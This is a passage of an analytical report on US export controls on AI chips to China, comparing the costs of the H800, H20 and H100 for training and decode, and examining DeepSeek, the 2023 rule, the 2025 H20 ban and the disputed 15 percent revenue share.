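The number of reserved blocks gives a rough upper estimate of how much the slower links slowed DeepSeek's training. If an H100 had needed none of its blocks for communication, and if speed rises in proportion to the number of blocks that compute, the same training would have run up to 18 percent faster (132 ÷ 112). The true figure is probably much lower, because an H100 cluster also has two networks and would have needed some of its blocks to move data between them.

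At equal prices, the H800's penalty against the H100 for training was therefore between 0 and 18 percent for a developer with DeepSeek's skills, and perhaps 15 to 40 percent for one that split its models in the usual way and did not overlap communication with computation. The A800's penalty against the H100 had been roughly 50 percent.

The rest of the cost to Chinese developers was engineering work. The penalty formula leaves this out because it is a fixed cost. A team that spends months rewriting its communication software spends the same whether it has 2,000 chips or 20,000, so the cost falls hardest on small companies. Other developers could avoid part of that work because DeepSeek published some of its code.

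The cut made little difference to decode. The plug-in card kept the H100's memory bandwidth, and Zhao and colleagues describe the server version as otherwise similar to the H100. When DeepSeek serves users, it sends tokens to the experts directly over InfiniBand, without going through NVLink or reserving any processing blocks. InfiniBand therefore sets the speed limit, in theory about 67 tokens per second for each user, and H100s with the same network would have the same limit. Nvidia's later GB200 system connects 72 chips by NVLink, and Zhao and colleagues calculate that its theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second. By 2025, owners of H800s had fallen far behind at decode, mostly because Nvidia's best chips had improved.

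### Did the control fail?

Many commentators took V3, and the reasoning model R1 that DeepSeek built on it, as proof that chip controls don't work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes more modestly that controls can't completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, went further and argued that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to innovate.

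Angela Zhang is right about some of DeepSeek's methods. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's links. But the largest savings came from using few weights per token and compressing the key-value cache, both of which would help on any chip. Dario Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's cost was in line with a trend in which the price of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. He has an interest in this reading because he heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and has campaigned for stricter controls. CSIS makes a similar point and adds that High-Flyer was preoccupied with efficient computing before the controls existed.

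The opposing view is that the United States put the limit in the wrong place. CSIS reports that the officials who designed the 2022 rule expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They thought Nvidia would need years to develop a better chip that was still legal. They did not know that Nvidia could lower a finished chip's link speed by blowing tiny fuses built into it, which is how it made the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, before Nvidia had announced the H800, but did not change the rule until October 2023.

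Buyers' behaviour supports this account. While the A800 and H800 were legal, there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling of the original chips, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. By early 2024, after the ban, smugglers were moving H100s into China in large numbers. Smuggled chips are expensive and come without support, so buyers had little reason to buy them while the legal version was nearly as good. The timing could also partly reflect how long it takes to set up a smuggling network.

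The H800 was as fast as the H100, so a model trained on H800s isn't evidence that limits on computing speed are futile. The V100 gives a rough idea of what the intended limit would have meant. It does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth of the H800's speed, so DeepSeek would have needed some 16,000 V100s to train V3 in the same time. With 2,048, training would have taken about 14 months. Both figures would probably have been higher because the V100 doesn't support FP8.

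A better limit in 2022 would not necessarily have prevented V3. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s before the controls began, which was enough for a run of this size. Those chips together had about one and a half times the 16-bit speed of V3's H800 cluster, though they lacked FP8. Amodei argues that the controls were meant to keep the millions of chips he expects future models to need out of China, not a few tens of thousands. By that standard, a run on 2,048 chips is weak evidence for or against the controls. In early 2025 the largest American cluster, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 chips.

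Both readings assume that DeepSeek used H800s, but it would have had a reason to hide any H100s it obtained illegally. CSIS considers DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s credible for V3, citing the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips with slow links. DeepSeek may still have used H100s for other work, as SemiAnalysis and some Chinese media have reported.

### DeepSeek on its own shortage of chips

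DeepSeek's own statements suggest that the controls had an effect. In July 2024, five months before V3, Liang told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). Zhao and colleagues describe a network design that could connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

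In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to less efficient model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. CSIS mistakenly presents this estimate as the penalty for using H800s. A fourfold need would be a penalty of 300 percent, far more than the chip's specifications could explain.

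In 2026 DeepSeek was still short of computing power. According to minutes of an investor meeting reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power, and he attributed every difference between them to the gap in computing power. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. If they are accurate, the company had fewer than 10,000 such chips of its own in early 2026. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 a year earlier, unless most of those chips belonged to High-Flyer or were only rented.

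Liang was speaking to investors, who might accept a shortage of chips more readily than other reasons for being behind. The newsletter The Low Down translated part of a transcript of the meeting, though the transcript is also unconfirmed. In it, Liang named another bottleneck, high-quality training data labelled by people, and said that neither money nor chips determined the speed of progress on it. He also said that American companies had not learned to keep costs down because they did not have to.

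*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, despite the shortage, DeepSeek's next major model matched leading closed models on many measures of reasoning in the company's own tests. Legal shipments of the H800 to China had ended more than two years earlier.

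## The October 2023 rule and the H20

Under the 2022 limits, Nvidia could keep a chip's full computing speed as long as it slowed the links to other chips. In October 2023 BIS ended that option by limiting computing speed regardless of link speed. Nvidia replaced the A800 and H800 with the H20, which has faster memory than the H100, equally fast links and about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed. Training on H20s cost more than twice as much as training on H100s, but for many models decode (generating output tokens) cost less than half as much.

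### What the rule changed

Explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. The description fits the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the condition on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. Both chips exceed that figure, so their slower links no longer exempted them, and applications to export them to China faced a presumption of denial. The government's order of 23 October brought the rule forward for Nvidia and ended legal sales of both chips. It covered all the company's data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

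The published rule contradicts itself on the links. In a reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that it "retains this parameter" in entry 3A090, but the entry's final wording contains no such condition. The BIS press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, confirms that the bureau removed it.

BIS also added limits on performance density, to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with many smaller chips. For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures combine as follows. (The entry sets no upper TPP limit in the second and fourth rows; the table leaves out the overlaps.)

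| TPP | Performance density | Requirement under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |
| Any other combination | | None |

The notification tiers cover weaker chips that BIS thought a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. The exporter has to tell BIS before shipping them, and BIS decides within 25 days whether the sale may go ahead without a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries after reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

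### Three chips for the gaps

The tiers left three ranges in which a data-centre chip needed neither a licence nor a notification:

- a TPP under 1,600, at any density
- a TPP from 1,600 to 2,400, with a density under 3.2
- a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, with a density under 1.6

On 9 November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. The H20 is a Hopper-generation chip, like the H100. The L20 and L2 are smaller cards from the Ada Lovelace generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*.

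| | FP8 operations per second | TPP (speed × 8) | Chip area | Density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 239 trillion | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | about 193 trillion | about 1,544 | | Irrelevant | TPP of 1,600 |

Nvidia seems not to have released a public data sheet for the H20. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer who asked for one was advised to contact the sales team. The speed in the table comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI developer StepFun, and *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), by engineers at TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, give matching figures. The area, from FPSBench's *GPU Comparison*, is that of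 the H100's processor, which the H20 shares. The L20's speed comes from a reseller's page, Viperatech's *Nvidia L20 Enterprise 48GB*, and its area from TechPowerUp. The L2's speed is less well documented, but its density makes no difference because its TPP is under 1,600.

The H20 and the L20 each come within 4 percent of a different limit. A chip with the H20's area could reach a TPP of about 2,600 with a density just under 3.2, so the H20 was limited by the TPP ceiling of 2,400. The L20 is smaller and would reach the density limit first, at a TPP of about 1,950. To exceed 2,400 without notifying BIS, Nvidia would have had to get the density under 1.6. That would take more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, which is nearly twice the H100's area and too much for a single piece.

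The density formula counts the whole area of the processor, even if some of its circuits are unused. Nvidia could therefore take the H100's processor, leave most of its computing capacity unused and get a density of 2.9 instead of 19.4. The rule did increase the silicon needed for a given computing speed, as BIS intended, since matching one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, each with a full-size processor. How much of the cost of that extra silicon buyers paid depended on Nvidia's prices.

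For gamers in China, Nvidia replaced the RTX 4090 with the RTX 4090 D. FPSBench reports that the new card has 456 matrix-multiplication circuits instead of 512. This reduction was enough to bring its TPP under 4,800.

### What the rule left alone

After the revision, 3A090 did not limit a chip's memory or its links to other chips. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 has and the full NVLink speed that it could not offer on the H800.

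| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 15% |
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 15% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| NVLink bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |

The H20's extra memory probably comes from one more stack of HBM. The H100 has five stacks, according to the Institute for Progress, which works out at 16 GB and 0.67 TB/s each. Six stacks would provide 96 GB and 4.02 TB/s, almost exactly the H20's figures.

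In December 2024 BIS restricted exports to China of HBM sold separately. The restriction did not cover memory already attached to a chip, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) pointed out in April 2025. Chinese chip makers could no longer buy the memory for their own processors, but Chinese AI companies could still get 96 GB of it with every H20.

The H20 is less than a sixth as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and at least as good at everything else that matters for AI, so a single percentage is a poor summary of its performance. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) puts the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, but none of the specifications supports that figure.

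### The penalty for training and for decode

The best price comparisons, from StepFun and ByteDance in 2025, both use the H800 in place of the H100. This makes little difference because the chips have the same speed and almost the same memory. StepFun estimates that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes the same price for an H100. DeepSeek also used $2 for the H800 in December 2024, so the price had probably not changed much by 2025.

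StepFun puts the H20's rent at $0.80 an hour, 40 percent of the rent for the faster H800. ByteDance's list of relative purchase prices puts the H20 at 35 percent of the H800's price. IFP gives an average price of roughly $12,000 for an H20. At these ratios, an H800 would cost $30,000 to $34,000.

At these prices, the H20's penalty against the H100 is as follows. The whole-cluster figures use the Institute for Progress's December 2025 method, with power draws of 400 watts for the H20 and 700 watts for the H100.

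| | Training | Decode limited by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to match 1,000 H100s | 6,680 | 840 |
| Penalty at rental prices | 167% | −67% |
| Penalty at purchase prices | 134% | −71% |
| Penalty for the whole cluster | 231% to 255% | −56% to −58% |

Chip prices are uncertain, which affects the exact percentages but not the contrast between the columns. With the H20 at $12,000, the two chips would be equally expensive for training if an H100 cost about $80,000, and for decode if it cost about $10,000.

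The rule had a large effect on training. The H800's penalty had been between 0 and 40 percent, depending on how well a developer could work around the slow links. DeepSeek's training run took two months on 2,048 H800s. A company would have needed about 13,700 H20s to repeat it in the same time.

The H20's fast links slightly narrow its gap with the H100. In the earlier example of eight chips splitting a model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, an H100 spends 19 percent of its time exchanging data if it can't compute at the same time. An H20 takes just as long for each exchange but much longer for the arithmetic, so exchanges take up only 3 percent of its time. In such a job an H100 does the work of 5.6 H20s instead of 6.7, and the penalty at rental prices falls from 167 to 124 percent. Developers who overlap communication and computing, as DeepSeek did, would gain less.

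The L20 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. ByteDance's price list also includes the L40S, which BIS restricted in 2023. The L40S costs 8 percent more than the L20 and has the same memory bandwidth but three times the arithmetic speed. A buyer who had to take the L20 instead paid 180 percent more per unit of arithmetic speed and 7 percent less per unit of memory bandwidth.

### Is the H20 faster than the H100 at inference?

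The best-known claim about the H20 is that it is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The claim comes from Patel and colleagues, who wrote in November 2023 that one of the new chips was over 20 percent faster at running language models. Mass production had not begun, so they estimated this from the specifications rather than measuring it in a benchmark. The figure is close to the H20's 19 percent advantage in memory bandwidth, as expected if bandwidth alone determined speed.

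IFP and others repeated the claim for inference in general, but inference includes prefill, which takes the H20 up to 6.7 times as long as the H100. If prefill takes up more than about 3 percent of an H100's working time, an H20 needs longer for the same mix of work. Because the H20 rents for less, it remains the cheaper chip at StepFun's rental prices until prefill reaches about 28 percent of the H100's time. Operators can also run prefill on other chips and keep the H20s for decode, as StepFun assumes in all its estimates.

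Nor does memory bandwidth always limit decode. StepFun calculated the cost of decoding with several models on different chips. Its results for three of them, in dollars per million tokens, show how much depends on the model:

| Model and length of text | H800 | H20 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8,000 tokens | 0.068 | 0.164 | 141% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32,000 tokens | 0.211 | 0.496 | 135% |
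| Qwen3 235B, 8,000 tokens | 0.143 | 0.075 | −48% |
| Qwen3 235B, 32,000 tokens | 0.535 | 0.206 | −61% |
| Step-3, 8,000 tokens | 0.063 | 0.080 | 27% |
| Step-3, 32,000 tokens | 0.191 | 0.154 | −19% |

Decoding with Alibaba's Qwen3 costs about half as much on the H20 as on the H800, or less, while decoding with DeepSeek-V3 costs more than twice as much. The difference comes from the key-value cache, which the chip rereads for every token. DeepSeek compressed this cache heavily, which saves memory but requires about 512 operations for each byte read, while Qwen3 requires only 32. The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, which is more than enough for Qwen3, but with DeepSeek-V3 it spends most of its time on arithmetic. The H800 can do 591, which is enough for both models.

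StepFun's figures are theoretical. The company assumed that every chip runs at its peak and serves enough users at once that arithmetic, rather than reading weights, limits the speed of the model's other layers. With fewer users, the H20 would compare better because reading weights would take up more of the time. StepFun also had its own model to promote, Step-3, which it had designed for cheap decoding on several kinds of chip.

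Both companies found that the H20 works best alongside a faster chip. An operator can use H20s for attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, and run the rest on chips with cheaper arithmetic. For Qwen3 at 8,000 tokens, StepFun calculates that combining H20s and H800s lowers the cost from $0.075 to $0.062. ByteDance built such a system from H20s and L40S cards and measured up to 1.86 times as much output for the same money as with one standard software package, and up to 3.24 times as much as with another. Chinese companies that had bought faster chips before October 2023 could therefore get more out of the H20 than companies that had not.

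### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Training on H20s was expensive but still possible. In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, then the largest openly available mixture-of-experts model of its kind. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent names the H20 as the training chip in the introduction to its published code. They presented this as the first public evidence that a Chinese company had trained a leading model on chips that the export rules allowed.

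They also looked for clues in the code. It calls a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation. It also turns on a method of direct data transfer between chips that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These features narrow the possibilities to recent Nvidia data-centre chips but do not distinguish an H20 from an A100 or an H800. The case for the H20 therefore depends on Tencent's statement, and IFP notes that the instructions accompanying that statement cover only fine-tuning, the short final stage in which a developer adapts a finished model. Tencent also had other chips, and had reported using A100s for an image model earlier that year.

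Tencent probably used H20s for at least part of Hunyuan-Large's training, which IFP estimates took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips reached 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the full run would take 16.4 million chip-hours on H20s or 2.5 million on H800s. At StepFun's rental prices, it would cost about $13 million with H20s, compared with $5 million with H800s. A company of Tencent's size can easily afford the extra $8 million. A model that needed a hundred times as much computing would cost an extra $800 million to train on H20s, and the buyer would have to find, house and connect far more chips.

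Gupta and colleagues conclude more broadly that better software has eroded the advantage the United States gained from its controls. They point to mixture-of-experts designs, smaller number formats and software that divides a model among many chips. These methods make training on H20s practical, but they also work on H100s, so an American company that uses them keeps most of its cost advantage. Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a rich company can train a large model despite a limit on the speed of each chip, but weak evidence that the limit didn't affect the cost.

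IFP used the same model to argue that Tencent had probably broken a different rule. Although the H20 fell outside 3A090, US law banned exporting it for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defines as a system performing at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within a certain volume. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach this limit and that a cluster just below it would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large. It considered a larger, illegal cluster more likely. But Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took, and IFP's count uses the chip's speed in a format that rounds numbers to fewer than 32 bits. At the H20's full 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, the limit would be about 4,500 chips.

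### Why reasoning models made the H20 more valuable

BIS wrote the 2023 limits "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips), according to the section of the rule that introduces them. At the time, developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data, and an exporter could reasonably treat a slow chip with fast memory as a product for running finished models.

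That changed with reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and its answers tend to improve as it writes more. The chip generates all of this text during decode. Suppose a user sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens. An ordinary chatbot might write 200 tokens in reply, while a reasoning model might write 10,000. Prefill, the H20's weak point, then makes up a smaller share of the work. The longer text also favors the H20. In StepFun's calculations, its cost advantage with Qwen3 grows from 48 percent at 8,000 tokens to 61 percent at 32,000.

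Training also came to include more decode. Developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is decode, and so is producing synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. A company could use H20s for this work and keep its faster chips for adjusting the weights. IFP therefore argued that inference chips had become essential for developing leading models, and it urged BIS to limit memory bandwidth too.

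DeepSeek's models increased demand for the H20 even though, by StepFun's estimate, they decode more cheaply on an H800. One reason is that Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 in China. Another is the H20's larger memory. R1, like V3, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A server with eight H800s or H100s has only 640 GB of memory, so the model doesn't fit. A server with eight H20s has 768 GB, which leaves nearly 100 GB for users' conversations. A hospital or bank that wanted its own copy of R1 could run it on one H20 server but would have needed two servers with the faster chips.

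H20 sales had been rising before R1 appeared. The analyst Claus Aasholm, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*, estimated that they grew 50 percent every quarter. IFP reports that Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024. By early April 2025, shortly before the United States began requiring a licence for the chip, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips.

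IFP described this order of 1.3 million H20s as more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of about 200,000 chips. That is correct by number of chips, but the order equals about 200,000 H100s in computing speed, or roughly one Colossus. In memory bandwidth, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, or eight times Colossus.

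## The H20 in 2025: ban, revenue share and Chinese refusal

In April 2025 the US government stopped exports of the H20 to China. By August it was granting licences for the chip and had said it expected 15 percent of the revenue. Few sales followed, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia earned about $60 million under the new licences, less than half a percent of the value of the orders ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed by early April.

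### The April notice

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to Chinese-owned companies in other countries too. The Commerce Department extended it to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, and to equivalent chips, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

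The October 2023 rule did not restrict a chip's memory or links. The April notice set the H20's levels as the limit for both. The word "or" in the notice means that a chip with the H20's memory bandwidth needs a licence even if it computes slowly and has no fast links. The word "combination" is less clear, but it could cover a chip that falls slightly short of the H20 on both measures.

BIS did this without changing entry 3A090, and the H20 still met its limits. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. US law already banned exports for that purpose, and the Institute for Progress had argued that Tencent's H20 cluster probably broke the ban.

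A published rule defines its measures and applies to every manufacturer, whereas a notice to a single company takes effect at once, and competitors may learn of it only if the company discloses it. The government had sent Nvidia such notices in August 2022 and October 2023, but each time a public rule had already set out the limits or did so within weeks. In April 2025 the public rule still did not limit processors' memory bandwidth, so a designer who followed it could build a chip that Nvidia was not allowed to ship.

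### What Nvidia lost

Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it had already made and parts it had agreed to buy. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion. It still sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter because customers stockpiled chips before the restriction, according to Nellis, a Reuters reporter. He put Nvidia's lost sales at $2.5 billion for the rest of the quarter and its expected lost sales at $8 billion for the next.

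| Period | H20 sales | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | Mostly Chinese companies, before the restriction |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | about $650 million | One customer outside China |
| August 2025 to early 2026 | about $60 million | Chinese companies with licensed suppliers |

At roughly $12,000 per H20, the $10.5 billion in lost sales equals about 875,000 chips. Together they would have had the computing speed of about 130,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of just over a million. The ban therefore deprived Chinese companies of far more capacity for decode than for training.

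The sale outside China gives a rough idea of how many chips Nvidia was left with. Nvidia reported that this sale of about $650 million let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge, or 28 cents per dollar of sales. If the rest of the stock had the same ratio of cost to price, a charge of $4.5 billion would correspond to about $16 billion in sales, which is also the reported value of the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The match may be partly coincidence, since the charge included parts that Nvidia had not yet made into chips.

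Nvidia could bear the loss. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told analysts that data-centre revenue grew in the quarter to July despite a $4 billion fall in H20 sales, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call.

### The August licences and the 15 percent

In July the administration reversed its policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The government began to grant licences in August. President Trump announced that he would grant them on condition that Nvidia paid the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The arrangement also covered AMD. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials presented it as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

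The government probably never collected any of this money. Many news outlets reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay, but the company told investors only that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent and had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia repeated this in its report for the quarter to October 2025, where it gave the expected share as "15% or more". A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition.

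In December 2026 a congressional inquiry produced more evidence. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told lawmakers he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the demand. News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) summarises his testimony from a report by the broadcaster MS NOW. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more accommodating in his testimony about payments on China sales. He said the company would comply with a revenue share if the government enacted it properly and applied it to the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The government had neither properly enacted the H20 arrangement nor applied it to the whole industry.

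Even full payment of the 15 percent share would have raised only about $9 million. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report of early 2026, puts H20 revenue under the August licences at approximately $60 million. Nvidia did not publish the number of chips sold, but at $12,000 each it would be about 5,000. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 1.3 million before the ban. In August 2025 Nvidia thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in a single quarter, according to Capital Brief.

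### Who would have paid the 15 percent

A revenue share raises the compute penalty only if the seller passes it on to the buyer. Suppose an H20 costs $12,000 and the government takes a share *s* of the selling price. To keep $12,000 after paying the share, Nvidia has to charge $12,000 ÷ (1 − *s*). The buyer's price then rises by:

price increase = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

For a 15 percent share, the increase is 17.6 percent. It is more than 15 percent because the government also takes 15 percent of the increase.

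| | No share | Passed on in full | Absorbed by Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $12,000 | $14,118 | $12,000 |
| Government receives | $0 | $2,118 | $1,800 |
| Nvidia keeps | $12,000 | $12,000 | $10,200 |
| Penalty against the H100, training | 134% | 175% | 134% |
| Penalty against the H100, decode limited by memory bandwidth | −71% | −66% | −71% |

The penalties are based on ByteDance's relative purchase prices and cover only the chips. The revenue share would raise the cost of a whole cluster by a smaller percentage, because it does not raise the cost of networking or electricity.

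How much of the government's 15 percent share Nvidia passes on to the buyer depends mainly on what else it could do with the chip. If another customer would pay $12,000 and the government would take nothing from that sale, Nvidia has no reason to accept less than $14,118 from a Chinese buyer, since 85 percent of that is about $12,000. If the chip is already in a warehouse and nobody else wants it, Nvidia does best at the price that brings in the most revenue. That price is the same with or without the 15 percent share, so Nvidia would keep it and bear the full cost of the share itself.

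New production falls between these cases. Based on the figures for the sale outside China, an H20 appears to cost Nvidia around $3,300 to make. If Nvidia keeps only 85 percent of the price, it needs about $590 more in sales revenue per chip to cover that cost. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a seller without close competitors passes on half of a cost increase to buyers. That would add about $290, or 2.4 percent, to the price of an H20. The increase would be larger if making H20s used memory and factory capacity that Nvidia needed for Blackwell chips, because Nvidia would then give up part of a more valuable sale for each H20.

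In August 2025 Nvidia still had a large stock of H20s that it had already written off, so it would probably have absorbed most of the share at first. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, thought the companies could pass the cost on, since Chinese customers were probably willing to pay. But if those customers would have paid 17.6 percent more, Nvidia could have charged them that before the government asked for a share. It might have held back to keep its customers loyal, or because Huawei, which owed Washington no share, was a growing competitor. Too few H20s were sold to show whether Nvidia could have passed the cost on. The nearest evidence comes from the H200. Nvidia reported that it could not pass on any of a 25 percent US tariff on that chip.

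Losing the H20 altogether could cost buyers much more than the revenue share. If Nvidia passed the whole share on to buyers, decoding on an H20 would cost at most 17.6 percent more. By StepFun's estimates for Qwen3, decoding on old H800s instead would cost 91 percent more for texts of 8,000 tokens and 160 percent more for texts of 32,000. The H800 was already the cheaper chip for training and for decoding with DeepSeek-V3, so a company with spare H800s lost nothing by using them for that work. But no one could legally buy more H800s, so a company that needed to expand had to look for Chinese chips, rent computing abroad or buy smuggled chips.

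### The legal objections

The US Constitution bars taxes on "Articles exported from any State". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Supreme Court has read this clause broadly, to forbid any tax that directly burdens exports. The court does allow user fees, which pay for a service the government provides to the exporter. A fee for inspecting a shipment could qualify. Fifteen percent of revenue would be hard to defend as a user fee, because the cost of reviewing a licence application doesn't rise with the price of the chips.

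But the clause may not apply if Nvidia's chips go straight from factories in Asia to China. Washington still controls such shipments through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. A second analysis from the Cato Institute concedes that the constitutional case is weaker for these chips because they do not leave from any US state.

The objection based on the Export Control Reform Act applies whatever the route. Under the act, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Several former officials pointed to this passage in interviews with Export Compliance Daily, and Lawfare argues that a percentage of sales revenue is plainly a fee. House members made both objections in a September 2025 letter, calling the payments unlawful under "both the spirit and letter of the law" (Office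 of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

The government offered little in reply. Morales reported that the White House said in August that the arrangement's legality and mechanics were "still being ironed out". The BIS official said the licences did not mention the payment, which suggests a possible defence that the companies were paying voluntarily, separately from their applications. But Trump undercut this defence when he announced the deal, because he described the payment as the price of the licences. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, called the deal unconstitutional on its face but said it might still technically survive in court.

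No court had to decide whether the revenue share was legal. Morales considered a challenge unlikely from the companies with the clearest grounds to sue, because they wanted the licences and Nvidia had reportedly negotiated the deal itself. Nvidia nevertheless warned investors that a request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation. For the H200, the government later used an import tariff instead of an informal payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* examines the legal basis for this method.

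### The argument over selling the H20

Nvidia's case for sales rested on money and software. Kress told investors that "every license sale we make will benefit the US economy", and that Nvidia wanted the support of every developer so that American technology could become the world's standard. AI developers write programs with tools made for a particular kind of chip, and Nvidia's tools, called CUDA, run only on its own products. The software argument is that if Chinese developers can't buy those products, they have to learn the tools for Huawei's chips, and their models may come to run best on Huawei hardware. Many of these models are free to download, so companies in other countries that use them would also have reason to buy from Huawei.

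Nvidia has an interest in this argument, but it also presented it to investors, whom the law forbids it to mislead. In August 2025 it warned that its platform could lose much of its influence if developers built the most popular open models for competitors' chips. A year later it wrote that its exclusion from China had helped competitors gain developers and customers, but it gave no figures for the effect.

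Trump defended the sales by calling the H20 "obsolete", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was close to right about training, but the H20 was still cheaper to use than the H100 for decoding with models such as Qwen3.

The Institute for Progress opposed sales because developers need cheap decode both to run reasoning models and to improve them. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the revenue share in particular. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips", he told the Associated Press (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, thought the arrangement could harm the economy and national security.

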